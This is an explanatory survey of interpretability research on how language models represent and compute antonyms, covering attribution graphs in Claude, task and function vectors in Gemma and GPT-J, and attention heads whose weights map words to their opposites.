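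### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese translations. Claude completed each with a word for "large" in the same language. The researchers divide the computation into an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language.

Features in the early layers represent the size aspect of "small" on that word's token. A group of antonym features becomes active on the last token in the middle layers. These features are typically active right before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. Together, the two groups lead to features for "large" that are active in many languages. Other features on the last token track the text's language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and help turn "large" into "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

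The claim that the three prompts share a mechanism rests partly on a count of shared features. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Ten of those 20 appeared in all three pruned graphs, while the other 10 had too little influence to survive pruning in at least one language. The count leaves out features outside the multilingual groups, so it overstates how much of the whole computation is shared.

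A broader comparison also supports features shared between languages. Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and measured what fraction of the features active on either version were active on both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

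The overlap in features between translations also grows with the length of the text, as Jermyn and Gurnee reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They expected this because the model represents meaning more fully as it reads, but they also checked whether stray activations could explain the increase. The last sentences of English paragraphs and their French translations shared more features than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. Both results fit their expectation, so a prompt of one short sentence should show less sharing than a longer text.

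Lindsey and colleagues conclude, however, that English is the default output. The multilingual "large" features often push more strongly towards the English word than towards the French or Chinese one, and those two languages depend more on features specific to one word in one language.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

If the operation, operand and language are separate, it should be possible to change one and keep the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried this for each:

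| Part | Where its features are active | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Early layers, token for "small" | "Small" to "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, last token | One language to another | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

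For the first swap, they collected synonym features from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "*. They then suppressed the antonym features on each of the three original prompts and activated the synonym features in their place. Although both sets of features came from English prompts, Claude gave a French synonym in French and a Chinese synonym in Chinese. The features for "large" weakened, and those for "small" did not change.

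The result is too specific for general damage to the model to explain. A large disturbance could stop a model from answering "grand", but would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in three languages.

One problem with this evidence is that the synonym features had to be about 4 times as active as they had been on the synonym prompt before Claude's answer changed, and the researchers used 6 times. If these features carried the whole signal for the operation, their normal strength should have been enough. Other features or the error nodes may carry part of the signal. The word "opposite" is also still in the prompt, and later attention heads can draw on it again. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if they share a mechanism.

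Lindsey and colleagues took the dot product of every antonym feature's encoder vector, which determines what activates the feature, with every synonym feature's encoder vector. All the products were positive. Among the decoder vectors, which determine what a feature writes, the lowest product was only slightly negative, so the two groups of features do not point in opposite directions. Asking for an antonym and asking for a synonym both call for a single word related to a recent one, and the two groups probably share that part.

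The operand swap is better evidence that the antonym features are general. The researchers replaced the size features on the token for "small" with heat features from an English prompt about "hot" and changed nothing else in the prompt. Claude then gave an antonym of "hot" in each language. The antonym features therefore work with at least two adjectives. However, both adjectives are gradable, and the features themselves respond to adjectives, so the result does not show that the same features would work for "buy" and "sell" or "parent" and "child".

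### How "small" becomes "large"

The graph leaves out the most important step. Antonym features and "small" features should jointly produce "large", but no direct edge shows what the antonym features contribute. Lindsey and colleagues think these features change where certain attention heads draw information from. The method holds attention patterns constant, so it cannot show this effect, and they call the case a kind of counterexample to their approach. Hanna and colleagues list the same weakness among the general limits of transcoder circuits.

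Suppose, using the same invented numbers as before, that a head turns "small" features into an input to a "large" feature. The contribution is 5 times the share of the head's attention that goes to "small". The antonym features raise that share from 0.1 to 0.8, which raises the contribution from 0.5 to 4. Because the graph treats 0.8 as a constant, it attributes the whole 4 to "small" and nothing to the antonym features, even though they account for 3.5 of it.

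Four months later, a team at Anthropic returned to the French prompt with a method that covers attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer, so that every edge between features in neighbouring layers crosses at most one layer of attention. They then measured how much each head contributes to an edge. For an edge from a "small" feature to a "large" feature, the contribution of one head is

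a_small · a_large · (v_large · W_O W_V v_small) · A,

where a_small and a_large are the activations of the two features, v_small and v_large are their directions, and A is the share of attention that the head gives to the position of "petit". The factor in brackets measures how far the head's own matrices turn "small" towards "large". A head contributes a lot only if it both draws on "petit" and converts what it finds there.

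Kamath and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads account for the edges from "small" to "large". To explain why these heads attend to "petit", they broke down the attention score, which is the dot product of a vector computed from the current position and one from the earlier position. If each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Features for "opposite" at the current position and for adjectives at the earlier one both mattered.

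Turning down the "opposite" features within these heads' attention scores made Claude much less likely to answer "grand". It began to predict "petit" itself and related French words such as "peu" and "faible". Turning down the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

These results fill in the missing step and show that the antonym features do only part of the computation. The features represent that the prompt calls for an opposite, and attention heads then seem to convert "small" to "large" while moving it to the last token. The evidence for this conversion comes from one pair of words. Kamath and colleagues warn that a head's label describes what it does on the prompt they studied, so these heads may do other things on other prompts, and different heads may turn "hot" into "cold".

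If Claude falls back to synonyms like "petit" as soon as the signal for "opposite" weakens, then suppressing the antonym features may have caused some of the change from antonym to synonym in the earlier swap, and adding the synonym features may have caused less of it. This makes the swap weaker evidence for a synonym operation, but does not weaken the case that the antonym features matter.

### Task vectors and why they are hard to decompose

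The Claude prompts all contain a word for "opposite", so the antonym features could depend on that word more than on the relation. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Gemma only an instruction to follow the pattern and a list of examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The model has to infer from the pairs that it should give antonyms.

The researchers wanted to know which features make up a task vector, which they computed by averaging the residual stream at the arrow tokens over many lists of antonym pairs. In Gemma 1 2B, they used layer 12, where task vectors had some of their strongest effects. When they added the vector at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", the model tended to answer "slow". Task vectors are closely related to function vectors, which come from the outputs of attention heads.

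Feeding a task vector directly into an SAE activated more than 10 features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The SAE's reconstruction of the vector also worked less well than the original. One reason is that an SAE is trained on activations at single tokens, while a task vector is an average over many. An average over "hot →", "big →" and "fast →" may contain traces of temperature, size and speed, a mixture that would have been rare in the SAE's training data.

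Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried a method that searches for a small set of features to match the vector as closely as possible. It could not keep both the number of features low and the effect on the model high. They therefore stopped trying to match the vector and looked for features that preserve its effect. Their algorithm, task vector cleaning, has three steps:

1. Start with the weights θ that the SAE gives to its features for the task vector.
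2. Build a new vector from these weights, add it at the arrow in prompts without examples, and measure how badly the model predicts the right answers.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce

L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁,

and repeat. L_NLL is the negative log-probability of the right answers, ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes extra features.

The second term pushes a feature's weight towards zero if the feature does not help enough. The team used 24 word pairs to adjust the weights and another 24 to evaluate them. For Gemma 1 2B, the adjustment took 100 to 200 rounds, or about 40 seconds, and removed about 70% of the active features while keeping or improving the vector's effect. Across other models, including larger Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3, it removed 50% to 80%.

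Cleaning selects features for their effect on the task, so we would expect the remaining features to affect it. The ordinary web text that activates them is better evidence that they represent antonymy, because the cleaning procedure never used that text.

### Executor and detector features

For antonyms, cleaning led to feature 11,618 at layer 12, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call an executor feature. In a phrase such as "hot and cold", it activates on "and", before the opposite appears. The texts that activate it most include "light and darkness, life and death" and "local and remote".

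They also searched for the features that feed into the executors, using a circuit method that estimates how much the model's performance depends on each feature. They found a second kind, which they call detector features. The antonym detector, feature 11,050 at layer 11, activates on the word that completes an antonym pair. The texts that activate it most strongly include a short-term target followed by a long-term one, and soluble fibre followed by insoluble fibre.

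Kharlapenko and colleagues added up the activations of each kind of feature on each type of token in their lists of examples. These are the shares, averaged over all their tasks:

| Type of token | Executor features | Detector features |
|---|---|---|
| First word of a pair | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Second word of a pair | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

In a list of antonyms, the detector is active when a pair is complete, as on "cold" in "hot → cold". The executor is active when an opposite should come next, as on the arrow after "fast". Despite its name, the executor cannot select a particular opposite, for the same reason that a single neuron cannot.

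"Antonym" may also not be the best label for the executor. The texts that activate it most strongly include "fresh and traditional" and "tropical and temperate", which are contrasts but not standard antonyms. The feature may instead represent that a contrasting word comes next. A model could learn this from ordinary text, where opposites often occur together in phrases such as "both X and Y". A list of antonyms could then activate a feature that the model learned for predicting such phrases.

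### Steering and ablation in Gemma

To test what the executors do, Kharlapenko and colleagues added one feature at a time at the arrow in prompts without examples, using 32 random pairs for each task. After preliminary tests, they set the strength to 15 for all features. Most features that strongly affected one task had little effect on the others. The exceptions mainly involved closely related tasks, such as translations from different languages into English.

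The main heat map of results for antonyms and the other tasks makes the features look more specific than they are. It shows effects rescaled within each task so that the weakest feature scores 0 and the strongest scores 1, with scores below 0.2 set to zero. Every task therefore has a feature with the top score, however small its actual effect. A separate map without the rescaling still supports the main finding, because each task vector usually contains just a few features that strongly help its own task, while the rest have weaker and less specific effects.

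In the reverse test, the team subtracted one feature at every arrow in lists with 32 examples. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 and chose one that lowered accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. Subtracting a feature was much less specific to its task than adding one, and subtracting features unrelated to any task also lowered accuracy considerably. An antonym executor can therefore help start the task in a prompt without examples, but this does not show that the model depends on that feature alone when it has examples.

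The link between detectors and executors was better supported. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the direction of each task's strongest detector while holding attention patterns fixed, the matching executor became substantially less active in the antonym task and in all but two of the others. In the antonym circuit they traced, the signal passes from the detector through an attention feature to executor features on the arrow token.

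Ablations of whole circuits suggest that two features are only a small part of the mechanism. Reaching a faithfulness of 0.6 took an average of about 500 features across the tasks, counted separately for each type of token, even though the team searched only layers 10 to 17. When they limited the ablation to layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 were enough. They also removed the most important features for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3. This had little effect on most other tasks, so the circuits are fairly specific to their tasks.

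### Evidence from other open models

Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the steering experiments in Gemma 2 2B and found executors about as specific to their tasks as those in Gemma 1. No single steering strength suited all features, so they chose one for each feature from a range of 30 to 300. The cleaned vectors seemed to contain more features with strong effects when the team used a dictionary of about 65,000 features instead of one of about 16,000. The team suspects that their penalty on extra features was too low, but the larger dictionary may also have split one feature into several.

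Harrasse and colleagues partly replicated the Claude circuit findings. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and built attribution graphs for several kinds of prompt, including *The opposite of "men" is "*. They also analysed Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how multilingual a feature is by the entropy of its activity across the five languages, which is highest when the feature is equally active in all of them. In the 12-layer models and in Llama, the most multilingual features were in the middle layers, as in Claude. The same was true of a model trained without English. A model with only four layers did not show the pattern.

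The language part of the Claude account has weaker support. Harrasse and colleagues also found early features that track the language after an opening quotation mark, but they did not find them consistently on other kinds of prompt. In their models, the output language depended mainly on a small group of features in the last layers that are active on much of the text in one language. Their interventions changed the language of the answer but did not try to swap antonym for synonym, so they did not test the operation part of the account. "Men" and "women" are also nouns, and a model could link them through gender without a general signal for opposites.

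Other groups have rebuilt the method. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organizations reviewed this work in August 2025. The replications reproduced, in small open models, many of the original findings on attribution graphs, though some parts of the graphs were missing or made no sense. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS project that also traces attention, so researchers can look in open models for the step missing from the first Claude graph.

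### One unit, a group, or many neurons?

The "antonym feature" in Claude is a supernode, a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues chose by hand, and they describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But the swaps show only that the group works as a whole. One member might have most of the effect, or each might be necessary for a different kind of prompt. The team studying Gemma could test features individually, and often found several competing detectors and executors for the same task.

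A dictionary can also split up something the model treats as a whole. The 2025 review gives addition as an example. Other researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may reproduce the right outputs without preserving the geometry. If a model turned words into their opposites through a smooth transformation, a transcoder could likewise represent that transformation as a set of separate features.

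Each attribution graph also describes a single prompt. The review compares these graphs to records of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, the graph for "small" and "large" doesn't show how the model finds antonyms in general. The operand swap extends the evidence to one more word, and Gemma's executor is more general still because it came from many word pairs.

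Neither study shows directly that antonymy is spread over many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how many neurons contribute to the antonym group. Gemma's executor is a direction in the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary, so the number of coordinates it involves does not show how many neurons contribute to it. Either feature could get its activation from thousands of neurons or from a handful. A direct test would measure how much each neuron contributes to the executor's direction on the arrow tokens, then remove the largest contributors one by one and track how quickly the feature's activation falls.

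## The case for attention heads that carry the relation

Attention heads contain no neurons but also write to the residual stream, so a feature there can get its activation without neurons. For antonymy, some heads might carry a signal that the prompt calls for an opposite, and others might turn "hot" into "cold" while moving it between token positions. Claude's circuit for "small" seems to include heads that turn a word into its opposite, but the evidence for them comes from one pair of words. Open models offer more evidence, because anyone can read their weights and replace the output of any head.

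### A task signal from ten heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a signal for antonymy in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 blocks of 16 attention heads each. They gave the model lists of antonym pairs, each list ending in a new word whose antonym it had to supply, and averaged the residual stream at the last token over many lists. When they added the layer-12 average to prompts that contained a word but no examples, GPT-J gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

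That average contains everything the lists have in common, including their format. To find the part that identifies the task, the team compared intact lists with shuffled ones. Shuffling turns "hot, cold; big, small; fast, slow" into something like "hot, slow; big, cold; fast, small", which keeps the words and the format but destroys the relation. They then tested every head:

1. Run the model on intact antonym lists and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average ā.
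2. Run the model on a shuffled list and record the probability of y, the right antonym for the last word.
3. Run the same shuffled list again with ā in place of the head's own output, and record the probability of y again.

The difference is the head's causal indirect effect:

CIE = P(y | shuffled list, head's output set to ā) − P(y | shuffled list).

If the probability of "short" after "long" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, for example, the effect is 0.05. Todd and colleagues averaged this quantity over shuffled lists for 18 tasks, including translation and naming capitals. The largest average for any head in GPT-J was about 0.053, so no head restores a task alone. They therefore took the ten heads with the largest averages and added up their outputs:

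v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.

This sum is the function vector for the task. Using more than ten heads helped little on most tasks in GPT-J, though the team used up to 100 in larger models.

At the last token, the ten heads attend mainly to the second word of each example pair. Gemma's antonym detector is active on those words, so the heads could be collecting evidence that each pair consists of opposites. However, the heads are not specific to antonyms, because the same ten supply the function vector for every task and only their average outputs differ. If GPT-J has a general representation of antonymy here, it is in the heads' outputs.

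### Antonyms from one vector

The antonym data consisted of 2,398 pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs. Todd and colleagues tested the vector only on words whose antonyms GPT-J could give after seeing ten examples, so their scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. When they added the vector at layer 9 and gave no examples in the prompt, GPT-J gave the right antonym 48.2% of the time. Across six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

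The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. After *The word "x", means*, GPT-J normally gives a definition, and the antonym appears among its next five tokens in only 1.5% of cases. Adding the vector raised this to 55.2%, with completions such as "finite" for "limitless" and "deterioration" for "improvement". Even after *The word x can be understood as a synonym for*, the rate rose from 2.4% to 52.7%, and one completion gave "heal" for "injure". For these sentences, the researchers added the vector again at every new token, which is a stronger intervention than adding it once.

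Todd and colleagues' result is better evidence for a general antonym signal than the swap in Claude, which covered two adjectives. Their examples span a wider range of words, including the verbs "sit" and "stand" and the nouns "marriage" and "divorce". Their synonym vector, however, had little effect in GPT-J, perhaps because most words have several synonyms and the test counts only one as correct. A direct comparison of the two signals, like the one in Claude, would therefore be hard to interpret.

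### The words in the vector and the words it produces

To check whether the vectors simply contain lists of likely answers, Todd and colleagues put each function vector through GPT-J's final step, which turns a stream vector into word probabilities. The capitals vector gave capitals, with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". These words suggest reversal, but they are not the antonyms of most words in the data.

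They are also not the words that the vector makes GPT-J produce. When the word to reverse was "static", adding the vector raised the log-probability of "dynamic" by 3.7, making it about 40 times as likely. "Evolving" and "flexible" rose by similar amounts, while "counterpart" rose by only 0.4 and "lesser" became slightly less likely. The vector is identical for every word, so the model must compute the specific antonym after the vector is added.

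In another test, the team built substitute vectors to match the original's word probabilities. A substitute that matched only the 100 most probable words produced antonyms 4.8% of the time. One that matched all 50,000 did so 39.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original. The second substitute may have worked because it was close to a copy, since 50,000 probabilities put many constraints on a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the word probabilities explain most of the vector's effect. For capitals, matching all the probabilities gave an accuracy of only 29.0%, compared with 83.2% for the original vector.

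Function vectors can also be added and subtracted, with partial success. Todd and colleagues took a vector for giving the antonym of the first word in a list, added one for copying the last word, and subtracted one for copying the first. The combined vector should make the model give the antonym of the last word. In GPT-J, it did so only 7% of the time, though even ten examples gave only 25%. In the largest Llama 2 model, it reached 47%, slightly more than the 43% from a vector extracted directly for that task. In that model, choosing a word and giving its antonym appear to be partly separate operations.

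### Why the effect fades in late layers

Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers. Their effect drops almost to zero about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the largest Llama 2 model, the drop comes after about block 48 of 80.

Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector sets off a computation in later layers. The residual stream carries each component's output to the final layer, so a vector that directly raised the scores of the right words should work as well in the last block as in the tenth. If other components have to process the vector first, adding it after they have run will do nothing.

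Simple algebra shows what sort of computation this must be. Let h be the stream for a particular word, and suppose that everything after the addition were a linear function L. Then

L(h + v) = L(h) + L(v).

The second term is the same for every word, so the vector would raise the score of "cold" as much after "long" as after "hot". Some component has to combine the vector with the word non-linearly to raise the scores of different antonyms for different words. An attention score can do this because it multiplies information from two positions. A neuron can too, if it becomes active only when both "opposite wanted" and "hot" are present.

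Part of the fade could occur because the residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed size makes less difference late in the network. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Todd and colleagues point to the word-vector arithmetic that Jack Merullo and colleagues found in transformers, which works best in late layers and hardly at all in early ones. Late additions can therefore change a model's answer if they supply the answer itself.

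### Choosing heads by how far they depart from their average

The causal test is slow, since it requires a separate run for each of GPT-J's 448 heads on every shuffled list. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, select heads without shuffled lists. They first estimate what a head normally does, using a large sample of web text. For a current token of type s, the estimate is

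ẑ(s) = Σ P(s,t) · v(t), summed over token types t,

where P(s,t) is the average share of attention that tokens of type s give to tokens of type t, and v(t) is what the head would move from an average token of type t. They call this estimate a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average.

Their antonym lists look like "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", so the model has to answer at a colon. For each head, they compute

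r = (average output at the last colon of antonym lists) − ẑ(colon).

A large r means that a head's output at these colons differs from its usual output at colons. Adler and colleagues take the ten heads with the largest r. They also build the function vector from r instead of the raw average, which removes the output that each head would produce at any colon.

They tested both ways of choosing heads with both kinds of vector, in GPT-J and in Gemma 2 2B. They had 60 antonym pairs and split them three times into 20 for building the vector and 40 for testing it. These are the shares of antonyms that the models got right without examples:

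| Heads chosen by | Vector built from | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | Raw average | 57% | 86% |
| Causal effect | Deviation r | 82% | 85% |
| Size of deviation | Raw average | 79% | 84% |
| Size of deviation | Deviation r | 76% | 85% |

In GPT-J, the four combinations performed equally well, while vectors from ten random heads got 0% to 1% right. The combinations' accuracy is much higher than the 48.2% that Todd and colleagues found in the same model, but the results are not comparable because Adler and colleagues used far fewer word pairs and doubled the strength of the vector.

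The 57% in Gemma is low mostly because the researchers added all ten outputs together at one layer. When they instead added each head's output at that head's own layer, the same combination reached 79%, and the other three were between 77% and 86%. The table is therefore good evidence that both selection methods find a usable signal for antonyms, but weak evidence that either method is better.

The small overlap between the two selections in Gemma is more surprising. They share only two of their ten heads, compared with seven in GPT-J. The heads selected by the causal method are mainly in layers 12 to 15, while those selected by the deviation method are mainly in layers 6 to 9. The earlier heads may pass the signal to the later ones, or Gemma may have more than one route for it. In either case, the ten heads selected by one method are not the only location of the antonym signal.

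Antonymy is also hard to study with the causal method. Even with shuffled examples, the models gave the right antonym an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the right French translation. "Cold" is easy to guess after "hot" even without useful examples. This leaves less room for any head to raise its probability, which makes the ranking of heads noisier. Still, when Adler and colleagues repeated the causal selection in GPT-J with antonyms alone, they recovered seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, including all of the top five. In Gemma, the same head ranked first for all six tasks they tried. Both results confirm that these heads carry signals for many tasks.

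Results from a much smaller model show that such a signal is not enough to produce the right answer. Adler and colleagues built a vector for capitals in GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks. With the vector, the model answered all 120 test questions with a capital city, but almost always the wrong one for the country. GPT-2 small is too weak at antonyms for a comparable test, but a model could fail at them in the same way, with a signal that the answer should be an opposite but no means of finding the right word.

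### Why a shift fails and a reflection works

A head that finds opposites needs a transformation that works in both directions. A fixed shift v cannot do this, because going from "hot" to "cold" and back would require 2v = 0. Todd and colleagues extend this argument to longer cycles. A fixed shift from each day of the week to the next would have to satisfy 7v = 0, yet a function vector for "next item" makes GPT-J output "Monday" for "Sunday" and "January" for "December". So a function vector cannot work as a fixed shift from one word to another, even though it is added to the residual stream.

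Multiplying by a matrix can. Suppose a model represents "hot" as (1, 1) and "cold" as (−1, 1). The first number is the word's place on the temperature scale, and the second marks it as a word about temperature. The matrix

diag(−1, 1)

reverses the sign of the first number and keeps the second. It turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) back into (1, 1). Geometrically, this is a reflection, and applying it twice restores the original word.

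Let a and b be the vectors for any two opposites. A matrix M that swaps them has the same structure. From Ma = b and Mb = a, it follows that

M(a + b) = a + b and M(a − b) = −(a − b).

The matrix keeps what the two words share, a + b, and reverses what separates them, a − b. Both are eigenvectors, meaning that the matrix only multiplies them by a number, called the eigenvalue, which is 1 for a + b and −1 for a − b. This fits Murphy's definition, by which antonyms share every relevant property except one.

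A single reflection can also map words to their antonyms when the pairs differ in unrelated ways. Let "hot" and "cold" be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), and let "long" and "short" be (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0, 1). The matrix diag(−1, −1, 1, 1) swaps the words within each pair, although the two pairs' differences are at right angles. Luisto's observation that antonym pairs have no common direction to shift along therefore doesn't rule out a reflection, which can reverse several directions at once, including those for temperature and length.

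A single head that maps words to their opposites has trouble when a word has two. The opposite of "father" can be "mother", which requires the head's matrix to reverse gender and keep generation, or "son", which requires it to keep gender and reverse generation. One matrix cannot map the same vector to both. A model could use two heads, or earlier layers could add context to the vector for "father" before a head processes it. The second solution would also work for "dry", whose opposite depends on whether the text is about wine or weather.

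### Heads whose weights map words to their opposites

Each attention head already multiplies what it moves by a fixed matrix, W_O W_V, often called its OV matrix. Whether this matrix turns words into their opposites can be checked from the weights alone. With 54 common antonym pairs, or 108 words, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the model's vector for each word after the first block, which completes much of the work of representing single words.
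2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix.
3. Multiply the result by the model's final matrix to get a score for each of the 108 words.
4. Count how often the word with the highest score is the opposite of the original word.

In Pythia-1b, an open model built for research on training, head 1 of layer 9 chooses the right antonym just over 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a head choosing at random. Some of its errors are reasonable, such as pairing "loud" with "soft" when the word list pairs "loud" with "quiet" and "soft" with "hard".

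Of 13 models with between 70 million and 3 billion parameters, 11 have at least one head with a visible pattern of this kind. In the other two, the Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the highest-scoring heads are better described as category heads, which raise the scores of related words whether they are synonyms or antonyms. A category head in Pythia-1b maps "north" to "north", "south", "east" and "west". Such a head could supply candidate antonyms, but something else would have to choose among them.

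The eigenvalues of the antonym heads are consistent with a reflection. In nearly all the top-scoring heads, the largest eigenvalues are negative and have almost no imaginary part, so the matrix reverses those directions with little rotation. In the Pythia-1b head, these eigenvalues also have magnitudes close to 1, so there is little stretching. The category head does not have this pattern.

Negative eigenvalues are not conclusive, however, because a head that only suppresses the word it reads would also have them. In the two-number example, a suppressing head would reverse both numbers and turn "hot" into (−1, −1). This output has a dot product of −2 with "hot" and 0 with "cold", so the head lowers the score of "hot" without raising the score of "cold". The reflection's output has a dot product of 0 with "hot" and 2 with "cold", so it raises the score of "cold" without changing the score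 of "hot". Head 3 of layer 15 in Pythia-2.8b combines the two effects, raising the scores of antonyms and lowering the score of the original word.

An attempt to isolate the reversed directions and manipulate them directly was inconclusive. One difficulty is that a transformer represents a word it has read differently from a word it is about to predict, so the OV matrix has to translate between the two representations while it reverses the meaning. Single eigenvectors do not separate these steps. A head's matrix also cannot be a complete reflection. In Pythia-1b, each head can carry at most 256 of the stream's 2,048 dimensions and loses the rest. Reflection therefore plausibly describes what these heads do to part of a word's vector, but it is not yet an established mechanism.

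Weights also do not show whether a head draws on the right word when the model needs an antonym, but ablation can test this. A test on the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads fixed one head's output at its average and measured how well the model then predicted the second word of each pair in lists with one pair per line. The head with the highest score from its weights had the largest effect in two of the models. In the other two, a different head had a larger effect, perhaps because it carries the signal that an opposite is wanted, which the model also has to infer from the list.

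### A wider search through the weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied a similar method to 20 relations in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They write a head as a matrix of scores between all the tokens in the vocabulary:

M = E W_VO U,

where E contains the vectors for the tokens that the model reads, W_VO is the head's OV matrix, and U turns the result into scores for the next token. The head's score for a relation is the share of word pairs for which the second word is among the k highest-scoring tokens for the first. They set k to 10 for most models and to 25 for Llama, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. A head counts as implementing a relation if it passes this test for at least 15% of the pairs.

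For antonymy, they had about 90 pairs. They found antonym heads in all six models, and more of them than synonym heads:

| Model | Antonym heads | Synonym heads | Country-to-capital heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 7 | 60 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 3 | 26 |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 7 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 2 | 26 |

Because opposites have similar vectors, a head might pass the test without doing anything specific. To check for this, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads with random matrices whose entries had the same average and spread. In five models, none of these matrices passed the test for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

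However, the random matrices do not rule out category heads. A head that raises the scores of all temperature words could place "cold" among the top ten tokens for "hot". Such a head would also tend to pass the synonym test, so the higher counts for antonyms suggest that at least some of these heads do something more specific. The strongest heads are hard to dismiss in any case, since the best antonym head puts the right word near the top for 62% of pairs in Llama 3.1 70B, 60% in Pythia 12B and 37% in Llama 3.1 8B. Single heads cover capitals more completely, with the best heads in the same models reaching 87%, 97% and 49%.

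Elhelo and Geva also checked that the weights predict what heads do on real text. They used prompts such as "This is a document about hot" and looked at which words each head promoted at the last token. For antonymy, heads' scores from their weights correlated with their scores on these prompts at 0.85 to 0.91 in the same three models. Continuing these prompts doesn't require an opposite, so some heads may routinely write a word's opposite to the residual stream, while other components may determine whether the model uses it. All the models except GPT-2 XL also have two to four heads that lower the score of a word's antonym.

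The causal evidence is strong for other relations. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing random heads left it at 95%, and performance on control tasks did not drop. But antonymy was not among the ten relations tested. The evidence that models depend on antonym heads identified from weights still comes mainly from ablating single heads in four smaller models.

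The antonym heads are also not a separate group dedicated to antonymy. Elhelo and Geva found that heads implement a given relation to widely varying degrees, with no sharp line between a few strong heads and the rest. Many heads implement several relations. Depending on the model, 11% to 38% of the heads that passed at least one test implemented relations from more than one broad category, such as grammar and factual knowledge.

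### From the signal to the opposite

The two mechanisms could work together. After a list of antonym pairs that ends in "fast", the first group of heads would draw on the second words of the earlier pairs and write the antonym signal at the last token. The signal would then cause an antonym head to draw on "fast" and turn it into "slow", much as in Claude's circuit for "petit".

The experiments in open models have not shown, however, that the antonym vector acts through the antonym heads. Todd and colleagues did not identify the components that respond to the vector in GPT-J, and Elhelo and Geva did not include GPT-J among their six models. Neurons in the later MLP layers could produce the antonyms instead, either alone or together with the heads. Researchers could test this by adding the antonym vector to a prompt while removing the antonym heads. If GPT-J then stopped giving antonyms but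 still gave capitals in response to the capitals vector, the antonym vector would probably be acting through those heads.

### One vector without a neuron

If this view is right, a model can encode a relation as one vector without encoding it in any single neuron. The antonym function vector is a sum of the outputs of ten attention heads, which contain no neurons. The vector's individual entries are not meaningful units either, since the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. The coordinates inside a head are arbitrary too, because W_V could rotate the information and W_O could rotate it back without changing the head's output.

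A search through MLP neurons could therefore miss a general antonym signal carried by attention heads. It might find a neuron whose input weights align with the signal's vector, which would activate whenever an antonym was the expected output. That neuron could look like an antonym neuron even though it received the signal from elsewhere. The search might also find neurons in earlier layers that help recognize the example pairs, since the heads can only carry information already in the residual stream.

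A function vector is closer to a feature in a sparse dictionary, because both are directions in the residual stream. But it probably contains more than antonymy. Averaging over many lists removes what is specific to "hot" or "long" and keeps everything the lists share, such as the fact that a single English word comes next. Adler and colleagues' subtraction removes only the part that is typical of colons. The remaining extra content may be one reason the dictionary for Gemma split task vectors into more than ten features, and the cleaned version often worked better.

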